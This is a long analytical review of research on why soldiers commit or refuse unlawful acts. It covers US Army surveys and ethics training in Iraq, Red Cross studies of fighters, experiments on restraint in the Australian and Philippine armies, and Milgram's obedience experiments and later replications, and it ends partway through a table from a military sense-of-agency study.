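Among soldiers who spent 24 hours a week outside their bases in 2007, 48 percent of those who screened positive for a mental health problem had insulted civilians, compared with 27 percent of the rest. The figures for unnecessary property damage were 19 and 10 percent. This comparison accounts for time outside the base but not for what happened there. When Warner and colleagues accounted for combat, they found that post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) no longer predicted misconduct and that the strongest predictor was the frequency and intensity of combat. Combat may therefore produce the symptoms and the misconduct separately, in which case screening soldiers for PTSD would be a poor way to find likely offenders.

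The 2007 survey found no relationship between the number of deployments and unethical behavior, although soldiers on later tours had lower morale and more mental health problems. The first press reports had suggested a stronger link. The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers* quoted a New York Times account in which multiple and extended tours made troops more likely to lash out at civilians.

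The adjusted share of soldiers who had been attacked or ambushed fell from 66 percent in 2006 to 52 percent in 2007. If combat were the main cause of misconduct, misconduct should have fallen too. But insults and blows hardly changed, and property damage went up, though chance could just about explain the increase. This doesn't refute the combat explanation, because combat was still common in 2007 and other things changed between the two years. It does suggest that a moderate drop in combat doesn't quickly make soldiers behave better.

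None of this measures judgment directly, though the 2007 questions on sleep come a little closer. Soldiers averaged 5.6 hours of sleep a day, and junior enlisted soldiers who were short of sleep reported more accidents and mistakes caused by sleepiness. Officers who were short of sleep reported no more of these than rested officers did. The report tentatively suggests that officers underestimate how much tiredness harms their performance. If so, some officers giving orders may not notice when their own judgment is impaired.

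### The battlefield-ethics training

The 2006 results worried Congress, which required a plan to address them, and the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008) includes strategies for improving battlefield-ethics training. When the 2007 survey showed no improvement, the general commanding one of the divisions in Iraq ordered training for everyone under his command without waiting for the plan. Warner and colleagues evaluated the training in one of his brigades, which had about 3,500 soldiers.

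The division's psychiatrist led the team, including a military lawyer and a chaplain, that designed the course. Soldiers had told the 2007 survey team that slide briefings did little for them and that they wanted to hear from their own leaders. Each leader therefore taught the leaders directly below him, who taught their own subordinates, until everyone had taken part. Sessions lasted 60 to 90 minutes and used film clips. One clip, from *Platoon*, shows soldiers attacking villagers in a rage. In another, from *Black Hawk Down*, soldiers have to decide whether a child is a combatant. The leaders worked from a script and led a discussion after each clip.

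The training ran from 11 December 2007 to 30 January 2008, seven to eight months into a 15-month tour. Warner and colleagues took their "before" figures from 397 soldiers in the brigade who had answered the 2007 survey. They randomly selected 500 soldiers for the "after" figures about three months after the training, and 421 of them filled in an anonymous questionnaire.

| Answer | Before | After |
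|---|---|---|
| Damaged or destroyed property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Would report a unit member for mistreating a noncombatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |

Ninety-seven percent of those in the second survey said the training had made it clear how to respond toward noncombatants.

These changes are large, and chance can't plausibly explain them. The brigade's "before" figures were close to those for all the soldiers in the 2007 survey, so the general had not picked an unusually bad brigade that was bound to improve. The 23-point rise in willingness to report is much bigger than the 8-point effect of the legal reminder in the 2025 poll, and it was still there three months later.

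But the whole brigade received the training, so there was no untrained group to compare it with. A comparison was especially important because the second questionnaire reached soldiers in roughly the eleventh month of their tour, and the 2007 survey had found that misconduct declines after the ninth month for reasons unrelated to combat. Some of the fall in property damage would probably have happened without the training. The usual decline late in a tour does not explain why more soldiers were willing to report misconduct.

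Part of that change may have come from soldiers giving the answers their leaders wanted. The course covered the survey's findings on misconduct and on soldiers' reluctance to report it, and the soldiers' own leaders presented it, so soldiers would have known which answers were expected by the time of the second questionnaire. Even with no fear of punishment on an anonymous survey, they could still have wanted to give those answers. The second survey also drew a new random sample, so it cannot show whether any particular soldier changed his mind.

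The general could easily have gotten better evidence by randomly assigning half the battalions to take the course in December and the other half in March, then surveying both groups in between. The stage of the tour would then have been unlikely to explain any difference between them. Without such a comparison, the results are good evidence that leaders can change what soldiers say about reporting, but weaker evidence that the training changed what soldiers did.

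### No question about unlawful orders

The surveys measured attitudes, admitted acts and willingness to report. None of the published questions asked respondents to judge whether an order from a superior was lawful.

The answers to the reporting questions probably depend mostly on how a soldier feels about informing on his comrades, and less on whether he recognizes that something is wrong. Few soldiers can have thought mistreating a noncombatant was only as bad as breaking General Orders, the standing rules that ban things like drinking alcohol, yet the answers for the two hardly differ. Warner and colleagues found that 36 percent of soldiers in 2006 said they would report a comrade for the first and 37 percent for the second.

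The questions about misconduct have a different gap, because they cover damaging property or hitting someone only "when it was not necessary". A soldier who kicked in a door for no good reason but believed he had one would answer "never". The surveys therefore mainly count acts that soldiers themselves saw as wrong and miss those they misjudged. Training that taught soldiers to recognize more of their own misconduct could raise the reported numbers.

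The survey question that comes closest to measuring recognition of unlawful orders is whether soldiers had faced ethical situations in which they didn't know how to respond. About 30 percent said yes. Their answers don't show whether an order was involved, and they reflect only doubt that soldiers noticed. A soldier who wrongly believed that his platoon could lawfully shoot any man running from a checkpoint would have felt no doubt and answered no.

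## The Red Cross studies of what fighters know about the law and why they obey it

The US Army surveyed soldiers about how they had treated civilians, but not about what the law required of them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Geneva organization that helps victims of war and promotes the law of armed conflict, has asked fighters in many countries about the rules. *The People on War report* presents the ICRC's first large survey, which marked the fiftieth anniversary of the Geneva Conventions in 1999. The polling firm Greenberg Research questioned about 15,000 civilians and fighters in 15 war zones about which rules people should respect in war and why they so often break them. SWISSUbase, a Swiss research data catalogue, lists country reports on Bosnia-Herzegovina, El Salvador, Nigeria and Russia, among others, and a joint report on France, the United Kingdom and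 the United States.

For the ICRC study *The Roots of Behaviour in War*, Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard (2004) reanalyzed the answers with the University of Geneva. They found that respondents everywhere agreed on the general rules, whether they traced them to Islam or to human rights. But respondents more readily accepted the duty to protect prisoners than the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. One likely reason is that a prisoner is much easier to identify than a civilian near a firefight. Some respondents also objected to the distinction itself.

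Civilians supported the rules most strongly where war had lasted longest and killed the most people. In most countries, more civilians wanted armies to apply the rules than claimed to know them. People who had taken a side tolerated more violations than those who had not, and fighters tolerated even more.

### Agreeing with a rule and applying it

Muñoz-Rojas, a social psychologist, and Frésard, an ICRC delegate, also surveyed about 100 current and former fighters in each of four countries (Bosnia-Herzegovina, Colombia, Georgia and the Republic of the Congo). They asked the fighters what they knew of the rules, what they thought of them, whether they meant to comply, how they had experienced war and how they justified violations. They sent a separate questionnaire to most of the ICRC delegates who worked on teaching the law.

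The main finding was a wide gap between what fighters knew of the rules and how willing they were to follow them in combat. Fighters generally agreed that nobody may attack civilians, but they no longer agreed when asked more specific questions, such as whether they could attack civilians who were helping the enemy.

The report gives no percentages for this gap, and its definitions make the gap hard to interpret. "Acknowledging" a rule can mean either knowing it or accepting it, while "applying" a rule means only saying that one intends to respect it. The questionnaires therefore compare two kinds of answers and don't measure conduct. The conclusion that fighters endorse the rules and break them anyway is very plausible, but the evidence for it has to come mainly from the earlier research that the ICRC reviewed. That review is Frésard's (2004) companion volume, also titled *The Roots of Behaviour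 in War*. In its foreword, the two men quote the sociologist Reto Hadorn, who sees "practically no statistical relationship" between what people say in interviews and what they do.

The question about attacking civilians who help the enemy is also a poor test of whether fighters recognize what is unlawful. A villager who cooks for the enemy takes no direct part in hostilities and keeps his protection, but one who carries ammunition to a gun in action may well lose it. A fighter who answers yes may be thinking of the ammunition carrier and have the law roughly right. He may instead wrongly believe that anyone who helps the enemy is a target, or he may know that the cook is protected and intend to shoot him anyway. In the published results, all three count as weak commitment to the rule.

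The delegates thought that violations more often came from a deliberate intention to attack civilians than from difficulty identifying them. If so, better recognition would prevent fewer crimes than one might hope. But Frésard calls the ICRC's knowledge of war biased and partial, because its staff see war from the victims' standpoint. Victims can seldom tell whether the person who shot at them had made a mistake.

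### How fighters come to break rules they accept

Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard explain violations mainly by obedience to authority, conformity to the group and moral disengagement.

The Red Cross studies draw on Stanley Milgram's experiments to explain obedience. A soldier who regards his superior as legitimate passes responsibility up to him and lets him decide what the action means. If the officer calls a village an enemy base, the soldier sees himself as clearing an enemy base, and the officer doesn't need to threaten him. This kind of obedience makes the soldier less likely to recognize an unlawful order, as well as less likely to refuse it. He could still pass a test on the law that evening, because he knows the law but never applied it to the order.

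The two researchers also conclude that violations seem to result less often from criminal orders than from the lack of a specific order to respect the law, or from hints that superiors won't mind. In those cases there may be no unlawful order for a soldier to recognize.

A fighter conforms to his unit because he wants his comrades' respect, and he feels less responsible for what the whole unit does. Conformity is hard to separate from obedience after the fact. In a journal version of the report, Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard note that people asked to explain their conduct deny conforming and say that they obeyed. This is a reason for caution about court records and memoirs, since a man who says "I was ordered to" may have been following his comrades.

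Moral disengagement is a term from the psychologist Albert Bandura for the ways people suspend their own moral standards. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard adapt his scheme to war and sort the justifications by what they concern:

- *The perpetrator.* He sees himself as a victim who must kill his enemies before they kill him.
- *The act.* The cause is desperate, the enemy broke the rules first, or a phrase such as "mopping-up operations" makes the act sound routine.
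- *The consequences.* He denies or minimizes the harm, which is easier when he kills from a distance.
- *The victims.* He regards them as vermin, or blames them for what happens to them.

Some of these justifications don't stop fighters from recognizing a violation. A fighter who says the enemy did it first usually knows he is breaking a rule. The report notes that people can know an act is illegal and still consider it legitimate. Teaching him more law may even backfire, since the study found that fighters with ready justifications sometimes used their legal knowledge in bad faith to excuse their excesses. Euphemism probably impairs recognition more, because a soldier ordered to "deal with a target" may never ask who the target is.

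The process is also gradual. The report cites the psychologist Ervin Staub, who showed that groups come to accept, and then expect, treatment of victims that they would once have found unthinkable. Each abuse makes the next one easier, because a man who stops has to admit that what he did before was wrong. So an order that would have shocked a unit on arrival may seem ordinary after months of smaller abuses, and a test given during basic training would not reveal the change.

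The study describes these mechanisms much better than it shows how much each contributes. Frésard considers obedience the most decisive influence on a fighter's behavior, but about 400 questionnaires on fighters' opinions can't establish how the influences rank, and he and Muñoz-Rojas admit that their own convictions sometimes swayed them.

### Teaching law or teaching values

The 2004 study advised the ICRC to present the rules as a legal and political matter rather than a moral one. It argued that people can stretch a value to fit almost anything, so a fighter may persuade himself that a massacre is just even though it is still illegal. The study also dismissed the idea that fighters are morally autonomous, and concluded that the ICRC should concentrate on their commanders. Commanders should write the rules into doctrine, exercises and orders, and punish even minor breaches. The ICRC adopted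 this "integration approach". *Towards effective military training in international humanitarian law* (2015) likewise takes it as known that teaching the law is not enough to secure compliance.

The approach is weak when the order itself is criminal. If soldiers respect the law because their superiors tell them to, they have little protection against a superior who tells them to break it. Frésard's volume opens with a passage from J. M. Coetzee's novel *Age of Iron* in which a character says that only discipline keeps the soldiers from slaughter, and that discipline means "orders from above, that can change any day."

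In *The Roots of Restraint in War*, the ICRC's 2018 follow-up study, Terry and McQuinn rejected part of the earlier advice, arguing that denying fighters' moral autonomy contradicts court rulings that refuse to accept "I was only following orders" as a defense. For a longer critique, they refer readers to *Behaviour in war*, an article in which the legal scholar Dale Stephens considers moral inquiry and self-identity alongside the law.

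The court rulings don't necessarily contradict the 2004 study, because courts decide what soldiers must answer for, while the study made a claim about how soldiers behave. If both are right, the law demands more than many soldiers manage, as Chief Judge Darden feared in *Calley*.

The political scientist Andrew Bell's surveys and interviews of 409 Australian and 1,030 Philippine soldiers give Terry and McQuinn better support. The threat of punishment under military law strongly influenced these soldiers, especially officers, but comrades' informal norms and official "army values" influenced them more. Soldiers may prefer, though, to think they act from principle rather than fear of punishment.

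The 2018 study distinguishes three degrees of socialization, the process by which people adopt a group's norms. At the lowest degree, a soldier follows a rule only because he expects punishment or reward. At the next, he follows it because his group expects him to. At the highest, the rule is part of his identity, and he follows it because he believes it is right. The institution socializes soldiers formally through training, doctrine and discipline, while comrades do so informally by showing recruits how the unit actually interprets the rules.

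Australia held 11 formal investigations into hazing and other abuse in its forces between 1971 and 2009, and new cases kept appearing. Loyalty discourages reporting, so a close-knit unit with decent norms might refuse a criminal order more readily than a less cohesive one and still report less when one of its members commits a crime.

Terry and McQuinn want armies to get soldiers to think of a violation as "not who we are" rather than "against the rules". This should help on small patrols far from any commander. It also weakens the excuse that the enemy broke the rules first, because a soldier's idea of himself need not depend on what the enemy does.

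But a group can build its identity around almost any rule. One example in the study is the FARC-EP, the Colombian rebel army, which immersed its members in its own culture and taught them that rape was "not who we are". Available data suggest that its fighters seldom committed rape. But the FARC-EP also justified killing "class enemies", many of them civilians under the law. A fighter with this training would immediately recognize rape as a crime, but might not recognize the killing of these civilians as one. Terry and McQuinn accept that the law has to set the standard, and recommend teaching it together with the values behind it.

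### Who gives the orders

The study also compared different kinds of armed organizations, with two examples of each. They differ a good deal in where authority lies:

| | State armies and centralized rebel groups | Decentralized groups | Groups embedded in a community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls operations | Top leaders | Sub-commanders | Leaders inside and outside the group, by negotiation |
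| Levels of hierarchy | 9–17 | 5–8 | 1–4 |
| Rules | Written | Partly written | Unwritten |
| Application of rules | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |

Strict hierarchy doesn't by itself make a force more humane. In Colombia, the FARC-EP rebel group was sometimes two to four times the size of the ELN, a less centralized rebel group, but it committed seven times as many massacres of civilians. The FARC-EP could stop its units from committing crimes on their own initiative, so its leaders ordered most of its violence. The ELN had less control over its fighters, and some of their violence did not serve the group's political aims.

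Terry and McQuinn use political scientist Elisabeth Wood's distinction between "policy", which is violence that leaders order, and "practice", which is violence that they merely tolerate. A soldier in a centralized force is more likely to face violence as policy, so recognizing an unlawful order is the right skill to test there. In a looser group, he may face only practice, where his comrades have already started and his commander says nothing. Outsiders such as clerics may also have more influence over a decentralized group than over an army. The armed cattle keepers of South Sudan, the least centralized case in the study, have so little hierarchy that the legal idea of a superior's order hardly applies to them.

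### The bomb-maker experiment

Bell's Australian survey included an experiment that The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes in some detail. A commander asks a soldier whether to attack an insurgency's top bomb-maker, who is staying temporarily in a residential part of a medium-sized town. Killing him would make the area much safer. The force has taken every possible precaution, but it still expects civilian casualties. Different groups of soldiers received different information:

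| Added information | Support for the attack |
|---|---|
| None | Most in favor |
| The unit's legal officer says it would violate the law of armed conflict | Weaker support |
| Most of the unit thinks it unethical | Around neutral |
| Both | Opposed on average, most clearly among officers |

The legal officer's opinion and the unit's opinion both influenced officers more than they influenced enlisted soldiers. Officers may respect legal advice more, or they may be more used to advising a commander on an attack. The result also fits the "paradox of rank" described in Good Authority's *Australia discovered that its special forces committed war crimes in Afghanistan*. The junior sergeants and corporals who most influence the lowest-ranking soldiers are more resistant to norms of restraint.

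The most troubling result is in the second row of the table. The unit's lawyer had already told these soldiers that the attack would be illegal, so they did not have to recognize this themselves, yet their average support for it seems to have stayed above neutral. They may have doubted the lawyer. Australian and Philippine soldiers generally rated training by military legal officers poorly, seeing them as generalists without combat experience. Or they may have believed the lawyer but thought that attacking the bomb-maker justified breaking the law. The soldiers only gave a recommendation, so the experiment does not show how many would have refused an order to attack.

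The experiment also doesn't measure how often soldiers fail to recognize an unlawful order, because a soldier who received no extra information could reasonably have thought the expected deaths proportionate to the military gain, and the attack therefore lawful. No version had the legal officer approve the attack, so the results can't show whether soldiers would follow a lawyer's advice as readily when it favored force.

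A second experiment told soldiers that 25, 50 or 75 percent of their peers held a particular view of an operation likely to cause heavy civilian casualties. In both armies, the peers' opinion moved soldiers toward restraint, with diminishing effects above 50 percent. Terry and McQuinn conclude that trainers need to win over only half of a unit or less, which is encouraging if that half speaks up. But the peers' opinions in these experiments always favored restraint. In a unit about to commit a crime, peers may push against restraint, and the research would have been more useful if it had tested whether a legal warning still worked then.

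The study's best evidence on pressure comes from a training exercise at Australia's Royal Military College. Instructors deprived cadets of sleep and food for a week and tried to draw them into simulated unlawful and unethical acts. Many went along. When the instructors played back anonymized recordings in class, the cadets were shocked and said this had taught them more than anything else about preparing for battle. Their shock suggests that they knew the rules and either failed to apply them while exhausted or did not dare to object. The study doesn't report how many cadets gave in or what they were thinking, so it doesn't show which failure was more common.

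### Whether training changes soldiers

The 2018 study found that Australian and Philippine soldiers with more training in the law had adopted norms of restraint more fully, and that training worked best when it combined briefings and discussion with case studies and field exercises. Bell has since tested training more closely in the US Army, and *Combatant socialization and norms of restraint* (Bell 2022) describes a "combatant's trilemma" in which soldiers weigh military advantage, their own side's safety and the safety of civilians. Ratner's *How to Train Your Dragoon* illustrates the trilemma with an enemy outpost next to a family's house. An airstrike would destroy the outpost without endangering the troops but might kill the family. An assault on foot would spare the family but endanger the troops. Leaving the outpost alone would protect both but give up the military advantage.

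In a later account of his research for the ICRC, Bell compares 1,126 trainees at the start or end of three officer programs. The program at the Military Academy at West Point lasts four years and includes the most hours of training in the law and ethics of war. The Reserve Officer Training Corps (ROTC) trains students part-time at civilian universities, and Officer Candidate School takes three months.

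New West Point and ROTC cadets both tended to think that killing a civilian was justified to save a soldier, but not to accomplish a mission. Final-year cadets in both programs were significantly less willing than new ones to accept civilian deaths for the sake of a mission. West Point cadets also went from broadly accepting the killing of a civilian to save a soldier to broadly opposing it, and became more willing to risk their unit's safety to limit civilian deaths. ROTC cadets did not change on either point. Officer Candidate School also produced little or no change in candidates' willingness to risk their unit's safety.

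Civilian students showed no such shift over their time at university, so age and education alone probably don't explain the difference. The similar views at entry also make it less likely that West Point just attracts more restrained people. But Bell compared new trainees with different people who were finishing, and those who left before finishing may have had different views. His "training in the law" also included ethics and military law, and at West Point it came with four years of living in a military institution, so the results don't show what extra classroom hours would achieve at an ordinary base. In *The moral foundations of restraint*, Bell, Gift and Monten (2022) found that Democratic-leaning ROTC cadets generally gave civilian protection more weight than Republican-leaning ones.

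These questions measure priorities more than the ability to recognize unlawful orders. The law requires commanders to take feasible precautions for civilians, but it does not fix how much danger soldiers must accept to spare them, so a cadet who won't risk his platoon to reduce civilian deaths may still know the law well. Deliberately killing a civilian to save a soldier is much harder to defend legally, and only West Point cadets' answers to that question changed.

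Bell also asked veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan about their unit leaders. The veterans reported that West Point graduates enforced the law of armed conflict more often than other leaders did, but did not report that the graduates enforced general rules more. This makes it less likely that the veterans' answers only reflected a higher opinion of West Point officers. The graduates also seemed to emphasize values and protecting civilians more, but these differences were not statistically significant.

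Veterans who said their leaders had told them that protecting civilians was right, or part of being an American soldier, also said their units gave civilians much higher priority. The link held when Bell accounted for enemy threat, morale, unit discipline and time under fire. But this is limited evidence of how units behaved, because each veteran described both his leader and his unit, in similar words, and someone with fond memories of his platoon would probably agree with both statements. Terry and McQuinn cite an earlier analysis by Bell, based on conflict data from Iraq and Afghanistan, that found less violence against civilians in units whose officers had more intensive training in restraint. That is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what veterans say about their own units.

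The ICRC's *Military Training in International Humanitarian Law*, a report that followed from this work, concludes that training can make soldiers follow the law more closely, but that concern for their own side's safety and for military advantage tends to make them follow it less closely.

Joyce (2022), in *Soldiers' Dilemma*, reports less encouraging results from the Liberian army. She studied two norms that American trainers teach foreign soldiers, respect for human rights and obedience to civilian authorities, which would conflict if the government ordered soldiers to abuse people. When the norms conflicted in her survey experiment, soldiers put loyalty to their unit, the military and shared goals first, especially those with more US training. The training may have made them more loyal to one another, or the army may have sent its most loyal soldiers for training.

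## Milgram's obedience experiments and later tests with soldiers

Joyce asked Liberian soldiers what they would do when their norms conflicted, whereas the psychologist Stanley Milgram observed what people did. At Yale in the early 1960s, he had an experimenter order ordinary men to hurt a stranger and recorded the point at which each man refused. The Red Cross studies based much of their account of obedience on this work. But Milgram's participants were civilians following a scientist, and it is not obvious what can be inferred about soldiers from their behavior.

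### The 1963 experiment

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) reports an experiment with 40 men aged 20 to 50 who had answered an advertisement or a letter about a study of memory and learning. Each met a stern experimenter in a gray coat and a mild-mannered accountant who posed as another volunteer. A rigged draw always made the real participant the "teacher" and the accountant the "learner", who was strapped to a chair in the next room. The experimenter told the teacher to test the learner on pairs of words and give him an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The shock generator had 30 switches marked from 15 to 450 volts, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and finally "XXX". The learner received no shocks, but every teacher had been given a real 45-volt shock beforehand.

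At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and then fell silent. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. When a teacher balked, the experimenter gave up to four prods in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on", and ended the session if the teacher still refused.

Twenty-six of the 40 men went to the last switch. Nobody stopped before 300 volts, five stopped at 300, and nine stopped between 315 and 375. Yale psychology students had predicted that 0 to 3 percent would reach the last switch. With only 40 participants, the true rate could be from about 50 to 78 percent, but even 50 percent is far above the prediction.

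Many of the men who obeyed clearly thought they were doing something wrong. They sweated, trembled and stuttered, and some called the procedure senseless while they kept pressing switches. One businessman muttered "Oh God, let's stop it" and continued to the end. They had little to lose by stopping, since the experimenter had told them they would keep the $4.50 fee whatever happened. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* counts an act as obedience only if the person sees the demand as immoral.

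Some men stayed calm throughout, and their behavior doesn't show whether they saw nothing wrong or hid their unease. Those who protested didn't necessarily think the experiment was illegal. The experimenter had assured them that the shocks caused no permanent damage, and Milgram points out that people have only a vague idea of what a psychologist may ask of them. The experiment therefore measures whether some participants refused after recognizing a moral problem, but not whether any of them recognized that an order was illegal.

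### Distance, absent superiors and disagreement

Milgram ran more than 20 versions of the experiment, and the famous 65 percent comes from only some of them. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined the 21 versions in which obedience meant going to the highest voltage. Of their 740 participants, 43.6 percent did so. The versions below, most of them from Milgram's 1974 book *Obedience to Authority*, are the most relevant to armies:

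| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, pounds on the wall | 65% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Teacher has to hold the learner's hand on a shock plate | 30% |
| Experimenter leaves and gives orders by telephone | About 20% |
| Two other "teachers" refuse to go on | 10% |
| Two experimenters give contradictory orders | 0% |

Participants obeyed more readily when they were more distant from the victim. In a pilot version where the learner gave no sign of distress, almost every participant continued to the highest shock, according to Scientific American. The result was similar when the participant only helped with the procedure and someone else pressed the switch. Much military work is more like these versions than like shooting a prisoner. For example, a soldier who passes on coordinates doesn't see the victim or fire the weapon.

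Distance from the person giving the orders had the opposite effect. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, some participants told him they were raising the voltage but kept giving the weakest shock. They disobeyed without openly refusing, as a soldier does when he misses on purpose. An officer who relied on such reports would have counted them as obedient.

Obedience fell to 10 percent when two actors posing as fellow teachers walked away from the generator, one after the other, and the experimenter told the real participant to continue alone. Seeing others refuse may have convinced participants that the experiment was wrong, or shown them that nothing terrible happens to people who refuse. The second explanation would apply poorly to an army, where people who refuse may well be punished.

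When two experimenters of equal standing disagreed about whether to continue, no participant continued to the final shock. Only 20 people took part in this version, so the true rate of full obedience may not be zero. If it were 10 percent, a sample of 20 would still contain no fully obedient participants about one time in eight. The drop is nevertheless too large to be chance. Both experimenters gave commands, whereas a legal adviser only advises and the commander decides, so an adviser's objection may not stop an unlawful attack. In the bomb-maker experiment, Australian soldiers' support for the attack weakened but did not disappear when the unit's lawyer called it illegal.

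The versions of Milgram's experiment were small and differed in several ways at once, so comparing any two can mislead. Haslam and colleagues therefore used a regression to separate the effects of these differences. Eight factors predicted whether people gave the maximum shock, including distance from the experimenter, the experimenter's consistency, peer pressure to disobey, and closeness to the learner.

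### Replications that stop at 150 volts

Researchers can no longer run the full procedure because it is too distressing, so in 2009 Jerry Burger of Santa Clara University ran only part of it. In some of Milgram's versions, the learner cries out and demands to be released at 150 volts, and 79 percent of the people who went past that point continued to 450. Burger therefore stopped the experiment as soon as a participant showed willingness to continue past 150 volts. According to The Psychologist, 70 percent were willing, compared with 82.5 percent in the 1960s.

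If Burger's participants had then dropped out at the same rate as Milgram's, about 55 percent would have reached the last switch, but nobody knows whether the rates would have matched. Burger also told participants at least three times that they could leave and keep their $50. Alan Elms, who had assisted Milgram in 1961, said that the absolute levels of obedience in the two studies cannot be compared directly, according to HealthDay's *Researcher Finds Most Will Inflict Pain on Others If Prodded*. He thought the shortened procedure was still useful for testing what raises or lowers obedience. It has already cast some doubt on the influence of peers, because Burger's participants obeyed about as often after watching one other person refuse as they did without seeing a refusal. One dissenter may therefore have much less effect than two.

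*Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?*, by Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues, reports a shortened version of Milgram's experiment run in Poland. Of 80 participants, 90 percent pressed the last of ten switches, marked 150 volts. PsyBlog's *The Most Controversial Psych Study Is Repeated* calls this "the maximum level of electrocution", which is misleading because Milgram's switches went up to 450 volts.

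Two of the Polish researchers, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), repeated the procedure in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, but had half of their 80 participants teach the learner the material before testing him. They expected these participants to feel partly responsible for his mistakes. Of the participants who only tested him, 90 percent went to 150 volts, compared with 77.5 percent of those who had taught him first. Chance could explain that difference, but the experimenter had to prod the teachers significantly more often.

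Both figures probably overstate obedience compared with Burger's 70 percent. Grzyb and Dolinski left out the learner's final cry to be released, which gives people their clearest reason to stop. They also screened out volunteers who handled stress badly. They argue that stress pushes people toward refusing, so the screening may have removed some of the people most likely to refuse.

### Did participants believe in the shocks?

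Milgram wrote in 1963 that no participant had suspected the generator was a fake. Gina Perry, who wrote *Meta-Milgram* with two other researchers, later went through his papers at Yale and disagreed. In Milgram's follow-up questionnaire, only a little over half of the participants said they had fully believed the learner was getting painful shocks. Perry and other colleagues also published an analysis by Milgram's assistant that Milgram had left unpublished. It showed that in most versions of the experiment, people who fully believed in the shocks had stopped at lower voltages than people with doubts.

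A participant who thought the learner was acting didn't believe he was hurting anyone, so his obedience isn't evidence of how he would treat a real victim. If many participants thought this, 65 percent is too high an estimate of how many people would obey when they believed the victim was real.

Milgram's defenders can point out that about another quarter of the participants had some doubts but thought the shocks were probably real. People also don't usually tremble and dig their fingernails into their skin over something they take to be a trick. And participants who obeyed to the end had a strong motive to say afterwards that they never really believed the shocks were real, which alone could produce a link between doubt and obedience. Milgram's own best figure, the participants' rating of the last shocks as 13.42 on a 14-point scale of painfulness, is less persuasive than it looks because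 the question assumed that there had been shocks.

The questionnaire can't show how many of the doubts were genuine. Later experiments with real shocks are better evidence, since participants had no deception to see through and still rarely refused. But those shocks were much milder, and the victims had agreed to them.

### Why people obeyed

According to *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, Milgram first offered several explanations for obedience and settled on one in 1974. He argued that people under authority can enter an "agentic state", in which they feel like instruments of someone else's will and no longer feel fully responsible for what they do.

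The psychologists Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*) and Stephen Reicher reject this. Their account, "engaged followership", is that people continue because they identify with the experimenter and believe they are helping a worthy cause, in this case science. *Shock Treatment*, a paper in this tradition, adds that Milgram's ideas owed much to Hannah Arendt's portrait of Adolf Eichmann as an unthinking bureaucrat. Eichmann organized the deportation of Jews to extermination camps, and more recent historians have found that he believed in the work and showed a good deal of initiative.

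The results of the prods seem to support Haslam and Reicher. The first three prods are closer to requests, and they usually worked. The fourth is a plain order, and participants who heard it refused. If people felt like instruments, the order should have worked best. Grzyb and Dolinski reply that a polite request from an authority is still a command in practice, and that the fourth prod broke a promise that participants could leave at any time. Their point about requests is reasonable, since a superior who says "I'd like you to deal with those prisoners" is still giving an order.

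Milgram also asked participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering among themselves, the experimenter and the learner. Those who had refused blamed themselves most. Those who had obeyed to the end assigned only slightly more to the experimenter than to themselves, which only weakly supports the agentic state. But they answered after the session, and by then they may have begun to blame themselves more than they had while obeying.

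Engaged followership also has problems. In one test, social psychologists read descriptions of Milgram's versions and estimated how far participants would have identified with the experimenter and the learner. Their estimates correlated with obedience overall, but in one of the best-known versions they thought participants would identify more with the learner, and 62.5 percent of those participants had obeyed fully. Grzyb and Dolinski also cite an experiment in which people obeyed just as much when they thought they were helping with a commercial marketing test. Le and Caspar, in *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms* (2026), ordered people to give real shocks and found that those who identified more with the experimenter did not refuse less often. In support of the theory, *Engaged followership and toxic science* reports four online studies and concludes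 that people's willingness to follow a scientist depends partly on how they see the cause, although online participants have no experimenter in front of them to defy.

That difference may matter a great deal, because participants may simply have been afraid to confront the experimenter. In versions where people could stop without openly clashing with him, an average of 11.25 percent went to the end, compared with 54.61 percent in versions where stopping meant a clash.

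The three explanations predict failures at different points. A soldier in an agentic state may never judge the order. An engaged follower may recognize that it is unlawful but think the cause justifies it. A soldier who dreads confrontation may recognize that it is unlawful, disapprove, and obey anyway. Milgram's participants who protested but kept going fit the last description best. Those who stayed calm may have had other reasons. When Milgram interviewed his participants, they gave a wide variety of explanations.

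### Measuring the sense of agency in soldiers

Emilie Caspar, a Belgian neuroscientist, and her colleagues have looked for something like the agentic state in people who receive orders. They measure the sense of agency, the feeling of causing one's own actions. People tend to flatter themselves when asked about it directly, so the researchers use time perception instead. When people act voluntarily, the gap between the action and its result seems shorter than when something else causes the movement.

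Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, put two men at a table, one as "agent" and the other as "victim", and had them swap roles halfway through. The agent pressed either a key marked "SHOCK", which gave the victim a real, painful shock and earned the agent five euro cents, or one marked "NO SHOCK". A tone followed either key after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and the agent estimated the delay. He chose freely between the keys in 60 trials. In another 60, the experimenter told him which key to press and ordered a shock half the time.

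The first study compared civilian students with first-year officer cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. The second compared other first-year cadets with senior cadets and privates, who had each served about five years. The scores below show how far each group's estimates in the free trials were from the participants' own averages. A lower score means shorter estimates, which the researchers interpret as a stronger sense of agency.

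| Group | Score when choosing freely | Weaker sense of agency under orders? |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian students | −0.168 | Yes |
| First-year cadets (first study) | −0.026 | No clear difference |
| Senior cadets | −0.127 | Yes |
| Privates | −0.010 | No clear difference |

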